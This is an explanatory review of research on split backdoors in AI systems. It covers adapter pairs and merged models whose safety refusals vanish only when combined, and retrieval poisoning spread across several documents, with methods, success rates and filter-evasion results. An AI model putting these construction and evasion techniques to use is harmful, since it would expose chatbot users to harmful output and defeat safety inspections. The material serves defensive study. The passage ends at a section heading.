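This attack is a backdoor by the definition used so far, because the attacker chose the condition, the presence of both adapters. Ding mostly uses the term "compositional vulnerability" instead and reserves "backdoor" for attacks that need a trigger in the input.

With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker may be the only person who knows the trigger, but once someone loads Ding's pair, the model complies with harmful requests from anyone. At a compliance rate of 91.1%, the chance that three independent harmful requests would all fail is less than one in a thousand. The owner would therefore discover the problem almost immediately by testing the assembled system, but the same test could miss a secret input trigger.

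The attack is mainly a danger to people who don't run such a test. Someone who wants a model without refusals can use one openly harmful adapter instead of two disguised ones. But a company might add both disguised adapters to a public chatbot to improve its style and math, trusting them because each had passed inspection, and strangers could then get harmful help from the chatbot.

Other researchers do use "backdoor" for behavior that depends on the model's state, such as whether it has been quantized. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes them slightly. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that behaves normally with the original base model but gives wrong answers after the user quantizes the base, such as labeling one kind of unsafe content as safe. They class this as a backdoor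 attack and cite earlier "quantization-conditioned backdoors", as well as a model whose hidden behavior appears only after the user fine-tunes it. Their adapter still reacts to only one class of inputs, so it is closer to an ordinary backdoor than Ding's pair is. It also needs no second malicious component, because the user activates it by quantizing a benign base model.

### Follow-ups and missing replications

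The closest follow-up is *LoRango* (September 2026), which cites Ding's attack and applies the same principle to image generators. The trigger is the identity of the partner adapter. The first adapter adds a faint code to the model's intermediate activations. The second contains two opposing paths whose outputs nearly cancel. When the code is present, it disturbs one of the paths, so the outputs no longer cancel and the difference changes the image into something the user didn't ask for.

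With matched adapters, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images from the model SDXL and 97.9% from the older Stable Diffusion v1.5. Single adapters produced the attacker's result on 2.8% to 4.6% of images. Each rate is based on 3,000 images classified by another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also built four pairs of adapters and deliberately mismatched them, and only six of 1,200 images showed the hidden behavior. With eight pairs, none of the 5,600 images from mismatched adapters showed it, although the single adapters altered ordinary pictures more than those in the four-pair set did.

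The same experiments tested a case that Ding's control left out, in which the researchers loaded four unrelated adapters alongside a pair. The attack still worked on 87% to 99% of images, depending on the pair. It also worked on 95% to 100% after they moved the adapters to a related version of the base model without retraining. Removing one of the two cancellation mechanisms hardly affected the matched pair's attack, which still worked on 97% of images, but it made the single adapters distort pictures about 14 times as much by the paper's pixel measure. Keeping each adapter inconspicuous on its own therefore took a separate effort, much as it did in Ding's training.

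*LoRango* supports the general idea but doesn't replicate Ding's experiments, because it uses different models, a different hidden behavior and a different construction. The same is true of Li and colleagues' work on merged language models, although it does show a second research group weakening refusals by combining models. *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's vulnerability catalog, lists no independent reproduction of Ding's experiments.

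The specific figures so far come from one author's work with three 2024 models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might resist the attack or make it easier to split, and the existing results don't show which. The attacker also has to make both adapters, since Ding trained the two together and the attack didn't work when the programming adapter replaced either one. Within those limits, the experiments show that two adapters can each pass a test alone and still be unsafe together. A scanner that examines adapter weights also passed both of Ding's adapters, and a large repository has too many combinations to test them all.

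No one knows how often people would load such a pair. Ding worked offline and didn't upload the harmful adapters to any public repository, so no user could have chosen them.

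## How can a backdoor appear only after models are merged?

Ding's attack divides a harmful change between two adapters that the user adds to a model at full strength. Merging several models usually weakens each part, because the coefficients λᵢ are mostly well below 1. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work after a merge has to account for this weakening.

In most published attacks on merging, one poisoned model contains the whole backdoor and passes it on to the merged model. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models that each behave normally and produce a backdoor only when merged. In their conference slides, they compare the older attacks to sewage in beer and their own to Mentos and Coke, which are harmless separately but react when combined.

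### Why merging weakens an ordinary backdoor

Suppose a backdoored classifier normally scores the correct label 6 points above the attacker's label, and the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's label, putting it 4 points ahead. If a user merges this model at λ = 0.3 and the trigger's effect shrinks in proportion, the trigger adds only 3 points, and the correct label stays 3 points ahead. The correct label keeps most of its lead because the base model and the other merged models support it too, while only the poisoned model supports the backdoor. Real networks are less linear than this, but *BadMerging* reports that earlier backdoors in image classifiers worked less than 20% of the time after merging, because small coefficients shrank them in much the same way.

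That paper's solution was a backdoor that works with any coefficient. As Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains on blends of the outputs of a clean image encoder and a poisoned one. The blends stand in for merges that give the poisoned model more or less weight.

Language models make the attacker's job harder when the goal is an exact piece of text, because they produce it one token at a time. If a model gives each of ten tokens a 99% chance, the whole string appears about 90% of the time. If merging lowers each chance to 80%, the string appears about 11% of the time. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary backdoor into Llama 3 8B, and it worked on 100% of triggered prompts. After they merged that model with three clean ones, the backdoor worked on none, whichever of the four merging methods in their main comparison they used.

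The clean models' weight changes probably did little to counteract the backdoor directly. Zhang and colleagues compared the direction of a backdoor's weight changes with the directions of clean task vectors and found an average cosine similarity of −0.01, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Most of the damage to the backdoor seems to come from scaling the poisoned update down and from small errors that build up over the string.

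Attackers have several ways around this. LoRATK merges one backdoor adapter into many useful ones, while Merge Hijacking, an attack from 2025, works with whole language models. Merge Hijacking isolates the weight changes that make up a backdoor, drops some of them and enlarges the rest, so that more of the effect survives. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe it this way in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, adapted the attack to make models answer harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 93.3% of the time after a merge with one clean model but only 6.7% of the time after a merge with two. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it never produced the target text after merging. However, both teams were comparing Merge Hijacking with their own attacks, so they had little reason to get the best results from it.

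RogueMerge, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, prepares for the merge during training. At each step, the attacker picks a plausible merging coefficient, changes the weights slightly in the way that would most weaken the attack, and trains the model to show the backdoor anyway. This kept the attack's success rate at 99% to 100% after merging. The rate dropped to 84.3% when the clean models came from a slightly different version of Llama 3 than the attacker had used, a mismatch an attacker can't rule out. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 73% on the attacker's own kind of task and 88.7% on others.

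### Why split a backdoor if one model is enough?

A split backdoor needs more cooperation from the victim than RogueMerge does, and a single poisoned model can pass some inspections too. In one version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues made harmful behavior depend on a trigger, then tested the poisoned models without it. Before merging, three kinds of attack had success rates within 2.2 percentage points of those on a clean model. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have little reason to reject such a model.

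Splitting helps the attacker when the tester knows the trigger. The tester might have found it in another of the attacker's models, or reconstructed it with a scanner. An ordinary backdoored model would then fail the test. A model from Wang and colleagues' attack still gives the right answer, because it was trained to ignore the trigger. The tester would also have to merge the right models to expose the backdoor.

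Scanners that infer a likely trigger from a model's behavior are also less effective before the models are merged, because a model that doesn't respond to the trigger gives them very little to find. The detectors that Wang and colleagues tried mostly missed the separate models.

### Training two models against their own merge

In Wang and colleagues' MergeBackdoor attack, the attacker trains two models from the same base, each for a different task, such as sorting photographs of animals and vehicles or reading handwritten digits. Some of the training examples contain the trigger, but all are labeled correctly, so each model learns to ignore the trigger.

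During the same training, the attacker keeps a temporary merge of the two models, which the researchers call a shadow merge. The attacker gives it clean examples with correct labels and triggered examples with the attacker's label, then works out which weight changes would make the separate models ignore the trigger and which would make the shadow merge respond to it with the attacker's label. The attacker applies both sets of changes to the separate models, rebuilds the shadow merge from their new weights, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

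These demands would contradict each other in a linear model. When a user averages two linear models, the merged model's score for any label is the average of the two original scores. If the attacker's label scores lower than the correct one in both models, it must also score lower in the merged model. Neural networks can meet both demands because they have several layers, whose effects can multiply.

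Merging can create a backdoor that none of the original models had. For example, suppose a weight a in an early layer produces a signal when the trigger is present, and a weight b in a later layer turns that signal into support for the attacker's label. The support is a × b.

| Model | a | b | Support for the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 2 | 4 |

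Model 1 detects the trigger but doesn't act on it, and Model 2 would act on a detection signal that it never produces. Their average produces the signal and acts on it. This example proves only that averaging two models with inactive backdoors can produce a model with an active one. MergeBackdoor's training could find far more complicated arrangements, and nobody has shown that it relies on such a neat division.

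Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ViT, an image classifier; BERT, an older language model they used to classify text; and two larger language models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets, including traffic signs, satellite photos, movie reviews and news articles. Before merging, the attack success rate was at the level of random guessing in every case, and after merging it was close to 100%. They reported that accuracy on clean examples was comparable to that of normally trained models, both before and after the merge.

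A model that ignores the trigger still gives the attacker's label to examples for which that label is correct. If all labels are equally common, that is about 10% of examples with ten labels and 50% with two. A model that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative could therefore exceed the 20% limit for necessary composition without having a backdoor. For classifiers with few labels, a fair test would leave out the examples that already have the attacker's label.

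The project's published code shows that the two parts were adapters for the larger language models. MergeBackdoor therefore split a backdoor between language-model adapters in August 2025, seven months before Ding did. The attacks otherwise have little in common, since a merged MergeBackdoor model also needs a trigger in the input.

An attacker can't know how a victim will merge the models, so Wang and colleagues varied the overall strength of the merge, the relative weights of the two models, and the share of each update that the merging method discards. The attack's success rate remained high whenever the merged model kept its normal accuracy. People who merge models usually choose settings that keep accuracy high, so they are likely to preserve the backdoor as well.

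The attack also survived when the researchers merged additional clean models with the pair. Chen and colleagues object that MergeBackdoor assumes an attacker who controls all the specialized models, which they consider less realistic. These tests weaken the objection somewhat, because the attacker has to supply both matched models but not the other models in the merge.

### Splitting a change that removes refusals

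Li and colleagues published the TrojanMerge attack in April 2026. It first works out the harmful change and then divides it, whereas MergeBackdoor's training searches for two models whose merge has a backdoor.

Li and colleagues compare how a model's weights respond to safe and unsafe requests. From this they compute a change, H, to some of the matrices in the model's layers, and a model with that change loses much of its tendency to refuse. With two models, the attacker needs two changes whose average is H. Any such pair can be written as

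D₁ = H + R and D₂ = H − R,

where R can be anything, because it cancels in the average. Each model on its own therefore contains the entire harmful change together with a mask, and the other model contains the opposite mask. The attacker's task is to find an R that hides H in both.

Li and colleagues look for changes that strengthen or weaken the signals in the altered layer when a harmful request comes in, but don't change their direction, so that the model still recognizes the request as one to refuse. The changes should also affect the model's other abilities as little as possible. Both goals were necessary, because when the researchers pursued only safety, the models lost most of their abilities, and when they pursued only ability, the harm was visible in each model before merging.

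They tested three pairs, one from each of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, on the harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the share of requests that the merged model answered harmfully.

| Merge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models, task arithmetic | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Modified models, task arithmetic | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| Modified models, DARE | 76.9% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
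| Modified models, TIES | 66.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
| Modified models, KnOTS | 60.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Task arithmetic takes a weighted sum of task vectors. DARE sets a random part of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each vector, and where their signs differ across vectors, it uses the dominant sign. KnOTS rewrites the updates in terms of shared directions before combining them. The attack works with all four methods, at least at the settings most favorable to it. A merging method designed to preserve safety also failed to produce a balanced, safe merge of two modified models.

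### When the masks stop canceling

The formulas for D₁ and D₂ help explain which settings weaken the attack. If the user gives the models weights x and 1 − x, the merged model receives

x(H + R) + (1 − x)(H − R) = H + (2x − 1)R.

With equal weights, the mask disappears. A fifth of it remains with a 60/40 split, and four fifths with a 90/10 split. This fits the Mistral results, which hardly changed at 60/40 but were much lower at 90/10. Reducing the strength of the whole merge has a simpler effect, since the merged model receives only a fraction of H.

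The formula also suggests that averaging one modified model equally with a clean one would leave half of H and half of R, so the harmful change would be weaker and still partly masked. Li and colleagues don't report this test.

Random pruning can also interfere with the cancellation. DARE makes a separate random choice for each model, so it can delete an entry from one mask and leave its counterpart in the other. If it drops 20% of the entries, both counterparts survive in 64% of positions. If it drops 80%, both survive in only 4% of positions, exactly one survives in 32%, and DARE multiplies the survivors by five. Most surviving mask entries then have nothing to cancel them. In the experiments, the Llama 2 pair gave harmful answers to 76.9% of requests with 20% of entries dropped, while the Llama 3 pair was down to 14.2% with 80% dropped. But the Mistral pair stayed above 63% at every level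 of pruning, so losing the cancellation doesn't always stop the attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's architecture but don't explain it further.

TIES is harder to fit into this account. If the mask were larger than the harmful change at some position, D₁ and D₂ would have opposite signs there, and TIES might keep one and discard the other, which would probably weaken the attack. Instead, the rate for Llama 3 rose from 56.0% when TIES kept the largest 10% of entries to 88.1% when it kept half of them. Perhaps the mask is smaller than the harmful change in the positions that matter most, so the signs usually agree. This is difficult to tell from the published results because the models' ordinary fine-tuning also affects the signs.

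### How harmless are the separate models?

A split backdoor is useful only if each part passes as an ordinary model. Even before merging, one of the modified Llama 3 models was much less safe than its original. All six models also lost some ability, though Li and colleagues call the loss minimal. The table below shows ability as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model before merging | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, modified | MMLU, original | MMLU, modified |
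|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Tulu 2 (Llama 2) | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 chat | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Mistral chat | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| OpenChat (Mistral) | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |

The modified Llama 2 chat model answered about 137 of the 520 harmful requests, compared with about 16 for the original, a difference that anyone running the same test on both would see. The other Llama 2 model changed almost as much, so neither was strictly benign on its own, although the merged model was far worse.

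The harm is harder to detect in the Mistral models because their safety scores barely changed, but the models became less capable. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The chat model's score fell from 39 points above guessing to 23, a loss of roughly 40% of that margin. People merge models to gain abilities, so few would pick a model that had lost this much. The merged Mistral model also scored lower than a merge of the originals, 53.1% compared with 61.2%.

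Tulu 3 comes closest to what the attacker wants. Its rate of harmful answers rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and its MMLU score fell by 5.3. But its partner, the Llama 3 chat model, became much less safe, so the attack visibly degraded at least one model in every pair.

Whether a platform would notice the alteration depends on what it compares the model with. If the attacker uploads the altered Llama 2 model as a copy of the original, comparing the two exposes the change. If the attacker presents it as a new model, there may be no original to compare it with, and its harmful response rate of 26.3% is close to the untouched Mistral chat model's 25.0%. A fixed safety limit strict enough to reject the altered model would come close to rejecting the Mistral model too, which is popular and legitimate. Low MMLU scores wouldn't prove tampering either, since many legitimate fine-tuned models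 are mediocre. Li and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rose only modestly, for instance from 12.76 to 13.53 for Llama 2 chat.

MergeBackdoor seems to hide its parts better than TrojanMerge. The separate models kept roughly normal accuracy and responded to the trigger at chance level. But MergeBackdoor had an easier goal, because it only had to make models mislabel inputs that contain a trigger. TrojanMerge has to remove a model's general tendency to refuse, with no trigger to limit when the change applies.

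### One model that waits for any merge

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues described SMOKE, an attack that doesn't need a matched partner. The attacker alters one model, which refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After a user merges it with clean models that the attacker has never seen, the merged model complies when the trigger is present. The backdoor stays inactive until the merge, but it isn't a split backdoor, because all the malicious changes are in one component.

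Chen and colleagues explain this geometrically, treating each possible setting of the weights as a point. A boundary separates the settings that refuse triggered requests from those that comply. If a merge moves the weights by at most a distance ρ, the altered model must start within ρ of the boundary for a merge to carry it across. An ordinary safe model is unlikely to be that close in the right place, so the attacker has to put it there deliberately. Since the attacker doesn't know which models it will be merged with, SMOKE's training uses artificial weight changes in their place and adjusts them to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate.

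The researchers tested altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5 9B on 120 harmful requests. Before merging, none of the three models complied with any of the requests, even with the trigger. After being merged with one or two clean models, they complied with 86% to 96% of triggered requests. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which counts vague or useless answers as compliance. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the range was 72% to 86%.

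The merged models weren't entirely normal even without the trigger. By the phrase count, the merged Llama models complied with 8% to 18% of untriggered requests from this collection, compared with 2.5% when the researchers merged the unaltered base model. On HarmBench, the harder collection, one merged model complied with about 30% of untriggered requests. A careful owner might notice that something was wrong without discovering that a trigger made it much worse.

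Plain averaging eventually defeats the attack, for the same reason that it weakens ordinary backdoors.

| Models in an equal average | Triggered requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 0% |

When Chen and colleagues instead added every task vector at full strength, the backdoor still worked in a merge of seven models. But the merged model also complied with 92.5% of harmful requests without any trigger, so it had lost most of its safety. They suspect that the many updates interfered with one another. They report no merge of that size without the altered model, so it is unclear how much of this loss their attack caused.

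Because the altered model has to be near the boundary, other changes can push it across too. Storing the altered Llama model's weights in 8 bits made it comply with 91.7% of triggered requests and 72.5% of untriggered ones. Briefly fine-tuning the Qwen model on safety examples, which the researchers tried as a defense, raised its compliance with triggered requests from zero to 95.8%. Fine-tuning the Llama model on general instructions had almost no effect.

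This sensitivity may make the backdoor easier to test for than one split across a matched pair. A tester can merge the suspect model with any suitable clean model, although they still have to find the trigger. A clean model doesn't supply the missing half of a MergeBackdoor or TrojanMerge pair, so the tester may have to find the other malicious model before the backdoor appears.

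## How can a backdoor be spread across retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks documents for each question, whereas users of adapters and merged models choose which parts to combine, usually only once. An attacker who splits a false claim across documents therefore needs the search to return all of them for the same question and the model to connect them.

### How documents reach the prompt

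A typical system cuts its documents into short passages, called chunks, in advance, and a model called the retriever computes an embedding for each chunk. When a question arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for it too, and the system keeps the K chunks with the most similar embeddings. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that systems in practice often add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each of the K chunks and scores the chunks more carefully. The M highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used K = 100 and M = 5 in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*.

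A planted text has to remain usable after it is split into chunks, resemble the question closely enough to rank among the top K results, and then outrank the other candidates in reranking. Much attack research has used simpler systems that retrieve whole documents and have no reranker, so the attacks may succeed less often against the systems people actually run.

### A false conclusion from two documents

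Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, split a false answer between two documents. They illustrate the idea with the question of which country won the 2018 World Cup. The correct answer is France, and the attacker wants the model to answer Argentina. One planted document claims that Argentina won at the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other claims that the same team won both competitions. If v stands for the winner, a model that reads both can reason as follows:

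v(Olympics) = Argentina

v(World Cup) = v(Olympics)

so v(World Cup) = Argentina.

Neither document connects Argentina with the World Cup. The attacker can add documents to the corpus but can't change or delete existing ones, and knows the model only through its answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three standard question collections, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, the last of which often requires facts from several documents. The corpora contained between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. For each question, the attacker planted two documents and the retriever returned ten, so at least eight of the ten were genuine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave the attacker's answer to 88.0% of the Natural Questions, 83.3% of the MS MARCO questions and 90.3% of the HotpotQA questions.

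Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, gave the attacker's answer to only 46.0% of the Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the model has to draw the false conclusion itself. Their other results support this less clearly. The attack succeeded slightly less often on xAI's Grok 4 Fast Reasoning than on Gemini across all three collections, and it succeeded 80% to 85% of the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Small models may fail to make the connection, but among the larger ones, vulnerability shows no obvious increase with reasoning ability.

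### How much of the success comes from the split?

The genuine documents often contain the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues add a sentence to each planted document to make the model trust it or accept the connection. They also tested the attack without these sentences, and with the same pair of sentences for every question. The table gives the success rates on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Version of the attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
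|---|---|---|---|
| Two documents, nothing added | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Same added sentences for every question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| Added sentences adjusted to each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The two-document argument alone works on 40% to 66% of questions, which is already a serious failure. Adding fixed sentences helps little, and on MS MARCO it makes the attack less effective. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the sentences to each question. To do this, the attacker may query the victim's system up to 25 times and keep a version that works. The highest success rates therefore depend on the attacker being able to test on the system before planting anything.

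The additions could also make each document look suspicious to an inspector who hasn't seen the other one. In the published samples, both documents begin with the full target question, end with keywords from it, and contain a sentence about how the model should treat the information. One of them also contains the attacker's answer right below the question, so a model might copy it without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack with only one of the documents present, so they haven't shown that it needs both.

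### How often do both documents arrive together?

Suppose that a retriever returns document A for 80% of the relevant questions, and document B for 80% as well. Out of 100 questions, it misses A on 20 and B on 20. If these are the same 20 questions, the model receives both documents on the other 80. If the misses never coincide, 40 questions lack one document or the other, and the model receives both on only 60. If the misses are independent, the rate is

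0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%.

If a retriever returns each of n documents with probability p, the probability that it returns all of them is at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and at most p. For five documents at 80% each, the probability of returning all five can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and is about 33% if the documents are retrieved independently. An attacker who splits a claim across more documents therefore needs each one to rank very reliably, or all of them to rank well on the same questions.

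The two InceptionRAG documents are usually retrieved together. With each of three retrievers, both appeared among the top ten for at least 95% of questions. The lowest rate was on MS MARCO, where one retriever returned both documents for 95% of questions, only one for 3% and neither for 2%. Each document was therefore missed 3.5% of the time on average. If the misses were independent, both documents would have been missed on about 0.1% of questions rather than 2%, so the misses tend to coincide. This makes sense, since both documents contain the same question. When the researchers reworded the questions after writing the documents, one of the three retrievers still returned both 99.9% of the time.

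Repeated searching can also bring the documents together. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied agents that search several times before answering and keep the passages from earlier rounds. With such an agent, the two documents don't have to appear in the same top K. If each has an independent 50% chance of appearing in any one search, the agent has both after one search 25% of the time. After three searches, it has any given one of them 87.5% of the time and both 77% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller because the results of real searches on one question overlap a lot.

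### Hints in five documents

A backdoor split across documents can also rely on suggestion instead of a chain of reasoning. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread support for one false answer over five short documents. Most of each document is harmless background, and a small part makes the false answer seem more plausible.

They ran this attack in 108 configurations, covering every combination of two question collections, three retrievers, three values of K (the number of documents retrieved), three database arrangements and two language models. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a clean second database lowered it by 8.4 points, while poisoning that second database as well raised it by 11.0 points.

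Pereira and colleagues attribute these results to weak hints adding up. That is plausible, but their retrieval measure records only whether at least one planted document reached the model, not how many did. One of the five documents also supports the false answer more openly than the others, and retrieving more documents makes it more likely to be included. Separating the two explanations would require rerunning the test without that document.

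### What chunking and reranking do to planted texts

In 2026, two research groups tested older attacks on more realistic systems, and most of the attacks did badly. Nie and colleagues found that three attacks worked 84% to 96% of the time when the system retrieved whole documents, but 12% to 37% of the time when it used chunking and reranking.

Part of the reason is that chunking breaks up a planted document. Nie and colleagues divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. With chunks of 128 characters, roughly a sentence or two, the median ratios for the three attacks were between 0.30 and 0.34, so even the best chunk typically lost about two-thirds of that similarity. The reranker then removes many of the remaining chunks, because it ranks passages higher if they make sense by themselves and answer the question.

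Yang and colleagues tested reranking separately, using a reranker trained only on clean documents. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG, an early attack on retrieval, from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of a version of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated, fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. Without any attack, reranking raised the system's accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%. Many attacks copy the target question into the planted document to make the retriever choose it. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by attaching the question to every candidate before reranking.

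Both groups then built attacks for the more realistic systems. Nie and colleagues' version, which makes each chunk persuasive by itself, succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues' version succeeded 72.2% of the time in the Llama test when the attacker had access to the reranker, and 63.0% without that access. Chunking and reranking therefore work well mainly against attackers who haven't prepared for them.

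Neither group tested documents that work only in combination, but such documents would probably be less likely to succeed. InceptionRAG's copied question would no longer help if the system attached the question to every candidate. Chunking could also separate the copied question from the false claim below it. Most importantly, a reranker favors passages that answer the question directly, which a split attack is designed to avoid. The attacker could put the whole false answer into one chunk to improve its rank, but a filter that reads only that chunk could then find it.

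### Pairing planted documents with a poisoned retriever

An attacker who supplies the retriever as well as the documents can control when the system retrieves the planted documents. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to return planted texts when the question contained a trigger, and ordinary texts otherwise. They left the language model unchanged. With Vicuna as the language model, the attacker's answer appeared on 90.0% of triggered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 5.0% in a clean system. When the trigger was an ordinary phrase that users might type by chance, the rate was 89.0%.

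In this attack, the retriever determines when the backdoor activates, and the planted documents contain what the attacker wants the model to say. Someone who inspects only the documents may find false statements but no sign of the trigger. Testing the retriever on a clean corpus won't reveal the planted texts, although triggered questions might return odd results.

Xu and colleagues describe several later attacks with the same two parts. BaD-DPR (2025) uses grammatical errors in the question as the trigger for planted passages, while *Backdoored Retrievers* (2024) links a whole topic to one document containing malicious instructions. DisarmRAG (2026) and CAREAttack (2026) alter a retriever so that it promotes chosen passages for chosen questions. PR-Attack (2025) leaves the retriever unchanged and, as Yang and colleagues explain, coordinates poisoned documents with a trigger in the prompt.

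A trigger can also work without a poisoned retriever. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) wrote a single document that an ordinary retriever returns only when the question contains a chosen word or name. Repeating the trigger many times in the document didn't work, so they optimized the text against the retriever. *AgentPoison* (2024) also plants documents that respond to a trigger, and *BadRAG* (2024) uses triggers based on meaning instead of exact words.

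A poisoned retriever can also work without planted documents. Xu and colleagues trained a retriever to return one irrelevant but genuine document whenever the question contained a common word, which served as the trigger. They left the corpus untouched, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. For at least 99.8% of questions with the trigger, this document was among the top three results in every round of the agent's search. F1, a score for the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, was 22 to 30 points lower than on questions without the trigger.

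### Which of these are backdoors?

Few of these attacks clearly have both a trigger chosen by the attacker and parts in at least two components.

| Attack described by | What the attacker supplies | Trigger in the question | Split between components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two documents | No | Yes |
| Pereira and colleagues | Five documents | No | Yes, by design |
| Cheng and colleagues | Retriever and documents | Yes | Yes |
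| Chaudhari and colleagues | One document | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Retriever | Yes | No |

Cheng and colleagues' attack is a split backdoor in the strict sense. The attacks in the first two rows are better described as split corpus poisoning, because the false answer appears whenever someone asks the target question, without a separate signal from the attacker to turn it on.

This boundary is not entirely sharp, because the attacker did choose the target question. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) uses the term "trigger query" in its definition of ordinary corpus poisoning and treats attacks with trigger tokens as a subclass. As with Ding's adapters, an attack without a trigger is easier to discover, because anyone who asks the target question and knows the answer will notice that the system is wrong. At the other extreme, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)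 describes AGGD, which isn't a backdoor because it has no condition at all. It searches for a passage that retrievers return for many unrelated questions.

The hidden behavior can also be in the model that writes the answer. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the attacker supplies a language model that reveals the retrieved documents when a question contains a trigger. These documents are the victim's private data and contain no part of the backdoor.

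### What can a filter see in one document?

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need to split the attack across documents. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question, written as a story about how new evidence had overturned the old answer. The attack worked on 61% to 91% of questions, although the corpora were small, with at most about 9,100 clean passages. Splitting is useful mainly if it gets the planted documents past a filter.

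Zhang and colleagues tested InceptionRAG against five filters. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Filter | What it examines | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| RAGForensics | Each passage, read by a language model | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| FilterRAG | Density of the question's words in each passage | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
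| AVFilter | How unevenly the model's attention is spread over passages | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| MIS | Contradictions between pairs of passages | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| RAGDefender | Similarity between pairs of passages | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

RAGForensics is the defense closest to a careful reader who sees one document at a time. It held the three older attacks in the same comparison to success rates of at most 14.4%, so splitting the answer did help the attacker. But it still stopped between a third and a half of the InceptionRAG attacks that would otherwise have worked. If an attack needs both documents, the filter has two chances to stop it. A filter that passes each document 80% of the time passes both only 60% to 80% of the time.

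The last three filters in the table compare passages with one another, although Zhang and colleagues argue that existing defenses fail because they inspect documents in isolation. RAGDefender was the most effective of the five on two of the three collections, probably because the two planted documents resemble each other. MIS is poorly suited to this attack because it keeps the largest group of passages in which no two contradict each other. "France won the World Cup", "Argentina won the Olympics" and "the same team won both" are inconsistent as a group, but any two of them could be true together, so a check for contradictions would have to consider all three at once.

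Checks of the whole set can also fail simply because most of the retrieved passages are planted. Yang and colleagues tried RobustRAG, which gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, but it reduced the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%. They had planted five documents per question, and on average more than four of the five passages that reached the model were planted. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar vote against InceptionRAG, where it works better but lowers accuracy on ordinary questions that require two documents.

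A filter that reads one document at a time may still detect InceptionRAG. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so at least one of the two documents must contain a false statement. In the World Cup example, both do, since Brazil won the men's football tournament at the 2016 Olympics. A filter with access to reliable facts could reject either document without seeing the other. It would have more trouble with claims it can't check, such as statements about a company's internal records.

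Pereira and colleagues' approach doesn't give the filter this advantage, because its hints can be true and still lead the reader to a false conclusion that doesn't logically follow from them. They found that their documents looked mostly normal to a scoring method that examines one document at a time. However, they designed the method themselves, and it gives the most points to sentences that state the false answer, which their documents mostly avoid doing. A filter may have to examine the whole retrieved set to detect that every hint points to the same answer.

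## Do the pieces really stay inactive on their own?

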